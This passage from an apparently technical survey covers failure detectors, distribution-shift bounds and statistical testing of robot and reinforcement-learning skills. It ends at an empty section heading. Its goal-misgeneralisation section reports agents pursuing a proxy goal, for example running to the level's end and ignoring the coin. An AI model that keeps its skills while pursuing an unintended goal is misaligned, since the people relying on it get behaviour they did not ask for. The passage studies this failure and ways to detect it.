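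As Farid and colleagues point out, a weakness of this guarantee is that it averages over possible calibration sets as well as new rollouts. With 19 rollouts, about 42 per cent of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10 per cent, and about 8 per cent give one above 20 per cent. A PAC-Bayes bound instead holds with high confidence for the dataset actually used, but usually needs more data. For a fixed score, the tester can easily address this weakness by using the highest value from 29 successful rollouts as the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as in the scenario approach.

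### Alarms for robots that follow instructions

Recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Users can give such a robot an instruction it has never practised, so a separate detector for each task is impractical. *SAFE* (2025) describes a single detector for many tasks, a small network that computes a failure score from the internal activity of the robot's model. The network is trained on successful and failed rollouts from other tasks.

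To test how well the scores separate failures from successes, the researchers measured the chance, in per cent, that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one. A result of 50 is no better than guessing. In simulation, the version of the detector that did better on unseen tasks averaged 81 on familiar tasks and 78 on unseen ones. On a physical robot arm with 13 tasks, no method got above 64 on the unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that failures on these more varied tasks had less in common.

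They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on successful rollouts from the familiar tasks. A rollout on an unseen task isn't exchangeable with those, so the limit on false alarms is no longer proven. The false-alarm rate was close to the chosen level in two of the five sets of experiments and above it in the other three. *FailureSpot* (2026), which aims to find when a failure begins, also calibrates on familiar tasks, so it has the same limitation.

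A tester could restore the guarantee for a new random task by calibrating on one successful rollout from each of many randomly drawn tasks. The number of tasks then limits how low a false-alarm rate the tester can guarantee. One of the simulated benchmarks in *SAFE* had only seven familiar tasks. With one rollout from each, the lowest rate the tester could guarantee for an eighth task is one in eight, however many times the robot repeats the original seven.

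Collecting failed rollouts can be costly or dangerous, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that doesn't need them. It raises an alarm if the model's internal activity is unusually far from what it was on the training data, or if the robot keeps changing its plan. It detects changes of plan by comparing the movements the model planned a moment ago with those it plans now for the same stretch of time. Neither sign is conclusive, since a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation or fail in a familiar one.

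They tested the detector on real robots with two models they had fine-tuned for the tasks, using about 80 rollouts per task. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. With one model, the detector scored 0.93 on a task with cups and 0.91 on a task with a drawer. With the other model, it scored 0.63 and 0.68. This measure tends to be higher when failures are common, so some of the difference between the models may come from how often each one failed.

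## What happens when the tasks change or the examples mislead?

A statistical guarantee assumes that a skill will be used on the same mix of tasks from which the test tasks were randomly sampled. If users later ask for different tasks, the guarantee may no longer hold. A skill can also fail because several behaviours solve the example tasks used in training, and the agent learned one that works only on those tasks.

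### How far a guarantee stretches

The total variation distance measures how much a task distribution has changed. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old distribution, P, and the new one, P′, give to any set of tasks. If every task has a cost between 0 and 1, the expected costs satisfy

C(P′) ≤ C(P) + TV(P, P′).

If the distance is 0.2, we can turn the old distribution into the new one by moving 20 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from tasks on which the skill always succeeds to tasks on which it always fails. A failure rate of 5 per cent can therefore rise to at most 25 per cent. We can add the same 20 percentage points to a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. For example, 100 successes in 100 tasks give a limit of 3 per cent for the old distribution, which becomes 23 per cent for the new one at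 the same confidence level.

The damage is smaller if the skill's success rate varies less between tasks. Skill B from the earlier kicking example hits four targets 95 per cent of the time and the fifth 40 per cent of the time. If the fifth target's share of kicks rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the distance is again 0.2, but the average success rate falls by only 11 points, from 84 to 73 per cent. This fall equals the distance multiplied by the 55-point difference in success rate between the best and worst targets.

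The bound weakens quickly when the new tasks lie outside the old range. If a footballer practises kicks from distances spread evenly up to 30 metres and a match requires distances spread evenly up to 50, the total variation distance is 0.4, because 40 per cent of the kicks are longer than any she practised. A failure rate of 5 per cent could then rise to 45 per cent.

### A tighter bound that needs a known shift

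Majumdar and colleagues extend their PAC-Bayes guarantee to new distributions by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. They assume that the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is at most some budget B. The old bound first limits the cost C(P), and the new cost can then be no larger than the highest value that satisfies

kl(C(P′)‖C(P)) ≤ B,

where kl is the divergence between two failure rates. With a failure rate of 5 per cent and B = 0.08, the limit is about 16 per cent. A divergence of 0.08 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.2, so the simpler bound would give 25 per cent. The divergence gives a better limit here because it charges heavily for making rare tasks several times more common.

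They tested this on the simulated robot that drives among cylinders. In training, the cylinders were usually thin. In the new distribution, every radius from 10 centimetres to 1.1 metres was equally likely, which made the average radius 11 centimetres larger. The divergence was 0.0819. The table compares the resulting guarantees with those from training directly on the new distribution.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success after the shift | Measured success after the shift | Guarantee from training on the new distribution |
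|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72.4% | 91.9% | 83.0% |
| 1,000 | 76.2% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| 5,000 | 80.3% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 81.5% | 92.0% | 90.4% |

The guarantee covers every shift within the budget, including one that concentrates on the environments where the robot does worst. The measured success rate is therefore well above the guarantee, and training on more environments can't close this gap.

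The larger problem is that B is usually unknown in advance. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had specified both distributions. Someone who moves a robot from a simulator to a warehouse has no formula for the distribution of warehouse tasks. They could estimate the shift from a sample of those tasks, but if they can run the skill on the sample, an ordinary held-out test measures its performance directly. The divergence is also infinite if the new distribution includes tasks that had zero probability before, such as kicks of 30 to 50 metres.

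The bound is more useful for calculating how large a shift a user can tolerate. Suppose a tester has shown that a skill fails on at most 5 per cent of tasks and the user can accept 10 per cent. The failure rate is then guaranteed to stay within the user's limit for any shift with a divergence of up to about 0.02, a quarter of the shift in the obstacle experiment. The calculation doesn't establish whether the real shift is that small.

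A parameterised skill takes its task parameters as an explicit input, so the user can log them and see when the tasks change. If a planner starts to request one corner of a board more often, the log shows it without any further rollouts. The user can then combine the failure limits for different regions, weighting each by how often the planner now requests that region. This works as long as the mix of targets within each region stays the same and nothing unlogged, such as the friction of the floor, has changed.

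### Separating a shift from a lack of examples

A poor result on new tasks may come from a change in the tasks or from too few examples. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a bound that separates these causes. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) The learner first extracts shared knowledge, θ, from n training tasks and then uses it to produce a policy φᵢ for each task. (In this bound, θ does not stand for the parameters of a single policy.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

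[ √(2D) + √(2 I(θ; M₁…Mₙ) / n) + √(2 Σᵢ I(φᵢ; Mᵢ | θ) / n) ] / (1 − γ).

D is the divergence between the training and test distributions. M₁ to Mₙ are the training tasks, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The second term is large if the shared knowledge depends heavily on which tasks were in the training set, and Liu expects it to shrink as n grows. The third term measures how much can be learned about each task from its policy. It is an average over tasks, so it remains even with infinitely many tasks.

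Practising on more tasks from the old distribution therefore does not change D. With γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100, yet a divergence of only 0.08 adds 40 to the bound. For the footballer who practises up to 30 metres and plays up to 50, D is finite because this bound measures the divergence in the opposite direction from that of Majumdar and colleagues. But its value of 0.51 adds 101 to the bound, which exceeds the maximum return and makes the bound useless. The third term is also a problem for parameterised skills, because a policy computed from the task parameters usually contains a lot of information about the task.

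Liu also splits the divergence D between two environments into changes in the starting state, the dynamics and the rewards. A change in the starting state counts once, but the upper bound on the contribution from the other two grows with the number of time steps. For example, a divergence of 0.001 in the dynamics at each of 100 steps can add 0.1 to D. Users can apply this formula to help identify which change matters most, but it too becomes infinite if something happens in use that was impossible in training.

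To avoid infinite values, Liu considers training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a subset of it. The resulting bound suggests that adding training tasks barely related to the target tasks helps only a little. The bound can even get worse if the number of relevant tasks doesn't also increase.

### Training for the worst task

An agent that can't predict which tasks will become common can train for the worst case. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, change a standard method called MAML, which looks for starting parameters that adapt well to a new task after a small update. Ordinary MAML minimises the average loss after this update. The new version minimises the largest loss on any of the n training tasks:

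min_w max_i Fᵢ(w) = min_w max_p Σᵢ pᵢ Fᵢ(w),

where w is the starting parameters, Fᵢ is the loss on task i, and p is any set of task probabilities. The two sides are equal because the worst possible distribution puts all its weight on the hardest task. During training, the algorithm raises the weights of tasks with high losses and adjusts w to reduce the weighted loss.

If the worst loss on any training task is 0.3, the average loss is at most 0.3 however the proportions of the training tasks change. Collins and colleagues also prove a bound for a new task that is a mixture of training tasks. For example, if one training task is to hit random targets on the left of a board and another is to hit random targets on the right, a task that takes 30 per cent of its targets from the left and 70 per cent from the right is a mixture. But a 20-metre kick is not a mixture of 10-metre and 30-metre kicks,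 even though 20 is halfway between 10 and 30, so the theorem does not cover it.

The experiments used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In one, a network saw one example of each of 20 handwritten characters and then had to recognise those characters. Most of the training data came from large alphabets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Ordinary MAML | Worst-task version |
|---|---|---|
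| Training alphabets, weighted by frequency | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Training alphabets, equal weights | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Worst training alphabet | 33.9 | 82.4 |
| New alphabets, average | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| Worst new alphabet | 49.7 | 58.4 |

Ordinary MAML averaged 99.2 per cent accuracy but got only a third of the characters right in one alphabet. The worst-task version's average was 7 points lower, but its accuracy on the worst alphabet was almost 50 points higher. It also did better on new alphabets, but the theorem explains this only if those alphabets are mixtures of the old ones.

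In the other experiment, the network had to fit sine curves from a few points. Training used many curves with small amplitudes and a few with the largest amplitudes, and the test covered the full range. With five points per curve, worst-task training reduced the largest average error from 3.89 to 2.82 and raised the overall average slightly, from 1.02 to 1.09. About four-fifths of the test amplitudes lay in the middle of the range, which training had left out, so these results again go beyond what the theorem covers.

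A single impossible task can ruin worst-task training by taking up most of the training weight. Such a task undermines any worst-case standard. Worst-task training also can't protect against poor performance on a task unlike any of the examples.

### Warping a frozen skill

Another approach is to arrange the inputs so that a new task resembles those the skill was trained on. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) did this in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* for robots that had to arrange more cubes than in training. Adding cubes is a difficult shift because it also lengthens the state description.

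They started from a skill that moves one cube to a goal, and never changed its weights. A selection policy picks a cube, and the skill receives only that cube and its goal, as if the others were not there. A second policy, which does read the surroundings, then changes every number z that enters or leaves the skill to

m · z + o.

With m = 1 and o = 0, nothing changes. Changing o can move the skill's goal so that the robot goes around a stack. With m = 0 on an output, the second policy takes full control of that output, for instance to release a cube. This policy gives each of the other cubes a set of scores and keeps only the lowest value of each score across the cubes. These values mostly reflect the nearest obstacles, so thirty cubes produce the same kind of input as nine.

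The table gives success rates for a simulated gantry robot stacking cubes in towers of three. The policies were trained on one to seven cubes.

| Cubes | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 48% |
| Changes to the inputs fixed for each episode | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Original skill alone | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

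The method worked with almost three times as many cubes as in training. Nine of the ten rival methods already failed within the training range. Mattes and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell how those nine would extrapolate if they had learned the basic task. The version with fixed input changes did learn the task, so its decline is better evidence that continual adjustment helps.

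Results also depended on the arrangement and the robot. With thirty cubes, the gantry completed 90 per cent of lines but only 8 per cent of pyramids. With six cubes, a number within its training range, a simulated Panda arm with a gripper completed 75 per cent of stacking tasks but only 22 per cent of pyramids and 5 per cent of walls. On a physical Panda arm, a stacking policy placed all five cubes in 8 of 10 runs. This supports the transfer from simulation, but a test with five cubes does not support the claim about much larger numbers.

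Mattes and colleagues explain the decline through net progress per attempt,

ρ = p − λ,

where p is the probability that an attempt places its cube and λ is the expected number of placed cubes that it knocks out of position. If ρ is positive whatever has happened so far, the expected number of attempts for N cubes is at most N/ρ. On the stacking task, p stayed between 0.75 and 0.84, but λ rose from 0.17 with three cubes to 0.64 with thirty. Net progress fell from 0.64 to 0.11. At that rate, thirty cubes take up to about 270 attempts, while the time limit allowed roughly 240. With three times as much time, success at thirty cubes rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

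This calculation gives no guarantee for an untested number of cubes, because ρ changes with the number and the researchers had to measure it each time. A policy for pyramids trained on up to ten cubes made good progress with ten, but its net progress was slightly negative with twenty. The researchers also measured averages, whereas the theorem requires the same progress after every possible history.

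Changing the inputs cannot help if the robot lacks the information it needs. Mattes and colleagues give the example of two cubes of the same size with different friction. If the cubes need different handling but the policy receives the same inputs for both, it has to use the same fixed response for both.

### Hidden uncertainty in familiar tasks

An agent can face a similar lack of information even when it sees everything. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure but is hard to interpret.

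In a small set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly. Reading the map then succeeds 100 per cent of the time and looking through windows only 95 per cent, so ordinary training favours the map. But if the robot reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through windows would be much better in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

The new zoos come from the same distribution as the old ones, so this isn't a distribution shift. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know how to interpret it, because several interpretations fit the few maps it has seen. Ghosh and colleagues show that the agent therefore faces a partially observed problem, where it can't see everything that determines the result of its actions.

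They describe this problem by imagining that each episode begins with a random draw from all the MDPs that fit the training evidence. The agent is not told which one was drawn. If the prior beliefs behind the draw are right, a policy's average return over these MDPs equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new tasks is the one with the highest average, and it may have to explore, hedge between possible MDPs or change its behaviour as it gathers evidence. None of this is needed to act optimally in an ordinary MDP, because the best action depends only on the current state.

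Their experiment turned image recognition into a repeated guessing game. The agent saw a picture of an item of clothing and guessed its label until it was right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. A standard reinforcement learning agent always gave the same answer to the same picture, so after one wrong guess it repeated the mistake indefinitely. An agent that ruled out its failed guesses and tried the next most likely label did better on new pictures, although both did equally well on the training pictures.

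For instance, suppose there are ten labels, both agents' first guesses are right 90 per cent of the time, and an episode ends after 100 wrong guesses. The agent that keeps repeating a wrong guess loses 10 points per picture on average. The agent that eliminates each wrong label makes at most nine wrong guesses, so it loses at most 0.9 points per picture on average.

The same applies to a parameterised skill that receives an exact target position. For targets between its examples, it may still be uncertain which throw will hit. If the skill has several attempts, it should correct its aim after a miss instead of repeating the same throw. To encourage this, Ghosh and colleagues train an ensemble of policies to approximate the different possibilities, and report clear improvements on several Procgen games. A held-out test can at least detect the problem, since new zoos from the same distribution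 would reveal the robot's mistakes with maps.

### A coin that was always in the same place

A held-out test can fail to reveal that an agent relies on a misleading feature if every task in the distribution has that feature. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, where only the coin earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

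Going right and going to the coin earn exactly the same reward in every training level, so the agent can't learn from the reward which one the researchers want. Training on an unlimited supply of such levels would not help, and testing on a random held-out sample of them would not reveal the problem, because the agent would score very well. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent can no longer act sensibly, they call it a failure of capability generalisation instead.

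The success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The coin often lies on the way to the right, so an agent can collect it without pursuing it. When the trained agent missed a coin, it carried on to the right, and its slightly higher success rate may come only from being better at staying alive.

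Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Goal is a yellow diagonal line | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time (102 trials) |
| Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

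The behaviour in the second row is less clearly a mistake, since nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. It counts as a failure only if the user wanted a line. In the third row, collecting keys had been useful because keys were scarce, and the agent kept collecting them when it had more than it could use.

The remedy is to include training examples in which the competing goals require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45 per cent of those levels, as the baseline agent did, it loses less than 1 per cent of the total training reward, but that loss is the only difference in reward between the two goals.

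The new examples don't have to cover every possible case. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the agent learned to get coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around the top right corner, and the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore has to be found by testing.

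A teacher program that selects levels by regret, as Dennis and colleagues proposed, should help here. An agent that runs past a moved coin gets far less reward than it could have, so the teacher would give it more levels like that. But the teacher can do this only if its designer lets it move the coin.

Giving the agent the coin's position as a task parameter would not solve the problem by itself. If that position is always the end of the level, the network can ignore the input without losing any reward. It can also ignore one of two parameters that always change together. If every distant target in a footballer's practice is also high, the examples can't show whether the kick should depend on distance or on height. Before training, a developer can look for such patterns in the task parameters and add examples that break them.

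### When similarity is not enough

More varied examples work in these games because the tasks share something the agent can learn. But tasks can also look very similar and have no useful connection. For example, a robot might travel down a corridor with 40 junctions, turning left or right at each one, and get a reward of 1 only for following a secret route. Two of these tasks with different secret routes have the same layout and dynamics, and their rewards differ on only two of about a trillion possible routes. Yet the solution to one earns nothing on the other. If the number that identifies each task has no relation to its secret route, solving a thousand of these tasks doesn't help the robot with the next.

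Each of those tasks is hard to solve on its own. With a different reward, every task is easy on its own, but finding one policy for all of them can still be hard. Suppose each task specifies three turns, such as left at junction 4, right at junction 9 and left at junction 20, and the reward is 1 if the robot makes at least one of them. A random route succeeds seven times out of eight. Any two tasks give the same reward on at least three-quarters of all routes. Suppose also that at least one route succeeds on every task.

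Finding that route is the same as solving 3-SAT, a computer science problem that no known method always solves quickly as the number of junctions grows. So even when tasks have identical dynamics and mostly matching rewards, are each easy to solve alone, and share a perfect policy, an agent may have no practical way to find that policy.

This difficulty applies to a single policy that doesn't know which task it faces. A parameterised skill that receives the three turns as task parameters can make one of them. The secret-route tasks remain hard even for a parameterised skill, unless the task parameters contain information about the route.

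One solution can carry over if the tasks are more closely similar than in the corridor examples, where the rewards agree on most routes but differ completely on the others. If the dynamics are the same and no reward differs by more than δ, Barreto and colleagues' bound limits the loss to 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.01 at every step can reduce the return by up to 2 points out of a possible 100. A difference of 1 in even a single state makes the bound useless, because the policy might depend entirely on the reward in that state.

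## How should a skill be tested on unseen tasks?

A held-out test puts a valid limit on a skill's failure rate, but if the test is small, the limit may be too loose to be useful. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), robotics researchers usually report success rates from 20 to 40 trials. If a skill succeeds in 24 of 30 trials, the exact 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from about 61 to 92 per cent. The choice of tasks affects how much a tester learns from a given number of trials, and the tester has to make several decisions before the first trial.

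### Before the first rollout

The tester starts by writing down the task distribution, P, because a success rate applies to a particular mix of tasks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, specified such a distribution for a robot that had to put a carrot on a plate. The carrot started in one of three places with equal probability, and 20 per cent of trials included two distracting objects. The robot's policy succeeded in 68 of 100 trials. When 40 per cent of trials had distracting objects, it succeeded in 59 of 100. The gap may be due to chance, but a reader of either figure would still need to know which mix it came from.

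The tester then freezes the skill and draws the held-out tasks from P, preferably with a random number generator. Someone who picks test positions by hand may favour those that are easy to set up or that resemble the training tasks, and the interval would then reflect those choices instead of P.

The success criterion also has to be fixed in advance, or the tester may be tempted to count a near miss as a success. It should be specific enough for two observers to agree on whether a trial succeeded. In one test in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to grab a bowl, and a trial counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. This rule is clear, but it doesn't require the robot to lift the bowl, so the success rate doesn't measure lifting.

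Some testers give partial credit. Badithela and colleagues scored a pick-and-place task as 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for completing the task. Partial scores contain more information than success or failure, but their average can be ambiguous. A robot that always grasps the object but never places it averages 0.5, and so does a robot that completes half its tasks and grasps nothing in the rest. Testers who use partial credit should therefore also report the rate of complete success.

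The number of test tasks needed depends on how precise the estimated success rate has to be. For a success rate near 80 per cent and one rollout per task, a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 62 tasks. An interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 246, and plus or minus 2 points requires about 1,537.

### Why tasks count for more than repeats

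Suppose a skill always fails on 10 per cent of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. A tester draws 10 random tasks and runs the skill 100 times on each. All 100 rollouts on a task have the same result, so the 1,000 rollouts provide only 10 independent results. There is a 35 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the tasks on which the skill fails, in which case all 1,000 rollouts succeed. If the tester then treated the rollouts as independent, they would claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent.

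With n tasks and m rollouts on each, the standard error of the average success rate is

√( σ_B² / n + σ_W² / (n m) ).

Here σ_B² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks, and σ_W² is the average variance between rollouts on the same task. For a task with success rate p, the variance between rollouts is p(1 − p). More rollouts per task reduce only the σ_W² term, while more tasks reduce both terms.

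The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that this formula gives for three invented skills. Each skill has an average failure rate of 10 per cent, and every row uses 1,000 rollouts.

| Tasks × rollouts per task | Always fails on 10% of tasks | Fails half the time on 20% of tasks | Fails 10% of the time on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 0.95 |
| 50 × 20 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
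| 100 × 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A tester who doesn't know which of the three kinds of skill they have should use as many tasks as possible and repeat some of them to tell which kind it is.

Repeats also make sense when a new task takes a long time to set up. If preparing a task costs as much as c rollouts, the most efficient number of rollouts per task is about

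m = √( c σ_W² / σ_B² ).

For the skill that fails half the time on 20 per cent of tasks, σ_W² is 0.05 and σ_B² is 0.04. If setting up a task takes the same resources as 10 rollouts, running three or four rollouts per task gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget. With a total budget equivalent to 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points with four rollouts per task and 3.1 with one.

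How much results vary between tasks, and between repeats of the same task, differs from robot to robot. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, found that their robot arm behaved consistently when they repeated a set-up, so they ran each set-up only once. Badithela and colleagues warn that repeated trials from the same starting condition can end differently, because policies can be random and small changes in lighting or object position can affect the outcome. A short pilot test with several repeats on a few tasks can show which case applies.

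If a tester runs the skill more than once on each task, the confidence interval should treat the task, not the rollout, as the unit. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-task success rates divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. This approximation is unreliable when n is small or nearly all the rates are the same. For example, if the skill succeeds every time on all 20 tasks, the standard error is zero, but the true failure rate may not be. The held-out formula still works if the tester counts only one rollout from each task, chosen in advance.

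In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy on five starting conditions, with 10 trials on each. If success depends mostly on the starting condition, those 50 trials are not much more informative than five. They also chose the conditions because they resembled the training data. The results can show which version is better on those five conditions, but they are weak evidence about new ones.

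### Variation between training runs

Results can also vary between training runs. The same experiment compared two versions of a policy from a single run. The version trained for 70,000 more steps succeeded in 92 per cent of trials, while the earlier version succeeded in 56 per cent. This comparison is relevant to choosing between these two policies. To show that 70,000 extra steps usually help, the researchers would have had to repeat the training, because another run with the same data and settings could produce a better or worse policy.

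Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. Suppose the true success rates of policies from different runs of a method have a standard deviation of 8 points. With five runs, the method's estimated average has a standard error of about 3.6 points even if the tester measures each policy perfectly. A report should therefore state how many training runs, tasks and rollouts it covers, and whether its confidence interval is for one trained skill or for the training method.

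### Comparing two skills without wasting trials

To compare two skills, a tester can run both on the same held-out tasks. Suppose skill A succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and skill B on 84. If each skill had its own sample of tasks, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of 5.4 points. If both attempted the same 100 tasks, and B solved five that A missed while A solved one that B missed, the standard error would be only 2.4 points, because tasks that are easy or impossible for both skills no longer add noise. Alternating between the skills, as Zhao and colleagues did on their physical robot, also helps, because a change in the light or the equipment then affects both.

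The tester can save more trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary statistical test is valid only if the tester chooses the number of trials in advance and checks the result once. If two skills are equally good and the tester applies a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate at five evenly spaced points during the trials, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. Adding trials after an inconclusive result also raises the chance of a false positive.

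A sequential test lets the tester check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP for comparing the success rates of an old and a new policy. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials. After n trials of each policy, the test needs only n and each policy's number of successes. For every n, an optimisation procedure works out in advance which pairs of success counts are far enough apart to stop. It spreads the permitted error over the trials so that the total chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better stays within the limit, whatever the true success rates are.

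The table shows how many trials STEP needed for each policy. The permitted error was 5 per cent for the physical robots and 1 per cent for the simulated tasks.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available for each policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, earlier and later version | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
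| Carrot on plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket (simulated) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube (simulated) | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

STEP needed 392 trials of each policy in total across the three simulated tasks, instead of 1,500. Two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578, so most of the reduction comes from sequential testing in general. The paper's headline reduction of up to 32 per cent is relative to those earlier tests.

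STEP did not detect a difference between the two carrot policies after 100 trials of each, but one may still be better. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the true success rates were 68 and 76 per cent, detecting the difference reliably could take up to 500 trials of each policy. A few dozen trials are therefore usually too few to show which of two similar policies is better.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial-credit scores and reports that these can require even fewer trials than scoring only success or failure. The conclusion then applies to the partial score, so a policy that scores higher by getting closer to the goal may not reach it more often.

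### Choosing the next test

A tester can also save trials by choosing tests whose results are hard to predict. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, fit a model to the results so far and use it to predict how each policy will perform on each task. The model receives a numerical summary of the task's wording, so a result for picking up an apple can improve the prediction for picking up an orange. The next test is the one with the highest expected information gain, measured as

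H[y | D] − E_ω H[y | ω],

where y is the result of the test, D is the data so far, ω is one version of the model that fits those data, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose ten versions of the model fit the data. If all ten predict a 50 per cent chance of success, they agree, so one more trial would reveal little about which is right. If five predict certain success and five predict certain failure, the average prediction is still 50 per cent, but a single trial would rule out half of them. The method therefore gives priority to tests on which the versions disagree.

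Changing the task takes time, so Anwar and colleagues divide the information gain by 1 + λc, where c is the penalty for switching to the new task and λ sets its weight. If λ = 1 and c = 4, a test on a new task has to be five times as informative as one on the current task.

Liao and colleagues measured how many trials this kind of selection saves on a physical arm. They varied an object's position, the height of the table and the position of a camera, which gave 2,331 possible set-ups across three tasks. They tested the policy once on every set-up, at about a minute each, to measure its actual performance. They then replayed the recorded results in different orders to simulate a tester choosing set-ups one at a time, with a limit of 100 trials and the first 30 chosen at random. Active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to predict the whole set of results as accurately as random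 testing did at its best.

This method needs fewer trials to predict performance across the set-ups, but it doesn't provide a proved confidence interval. The chosen set-ups are not a random sample, so their plain average doesn't estimate the success rate on P. A tester can instead average the model's predictions over P, but those predictions may be wrong. The 30 initial trials are a random sample, so they can support an ordinary confidence interval, though it will be wide.

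### Adding simulated trials to a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a robot may do better or worse in simulation than in reality. Badithela and colleagues use a small number of paired trials to correct for this. They run the policy on N simulated tasks, and on n further tasks both in simulation and on the physical robot. If Y is a real result and f is the simulated result for the same task, the estimate of real performance is

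(1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose a robot averages 72 per cent on 700 simulated tasks. On 60 tasks attempted both in simulation and in reality, it averages 70 per cent in simulation and 62 per cent in reality. The simulator appears to overestimate the score by 8 points, so the corrected estimate of the real-world average is 64 per cent.

When N is very large, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences Y − f in the paired trials. The method therefore saves real trials only if these differences vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results have the same variance, this requires their correlation to be above 0.5.

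Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the average width of a 90 per cent interval fell from 18.7 to 16 points. The method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials than a tester would need to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent. But when the researchers left out π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulated trials no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

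The guarantee assumes that the paired tasks and the additional simulated tasks come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the paired objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional ones came from online collections of 3D models. The researchers removed models with no counterpart among the real objects, but the two sets may still differ in difficulty. The correction doesn't account for any such difference, because it compares real and simulated results only for the paired objects. A tester can avoid the problem by drawing all the tasks from P first and then choosing at random which ones to run on the robot.

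*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on fine-grained manipulation, applies the same correction to simulated scenes reconstructed from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting.

### Searching for failures

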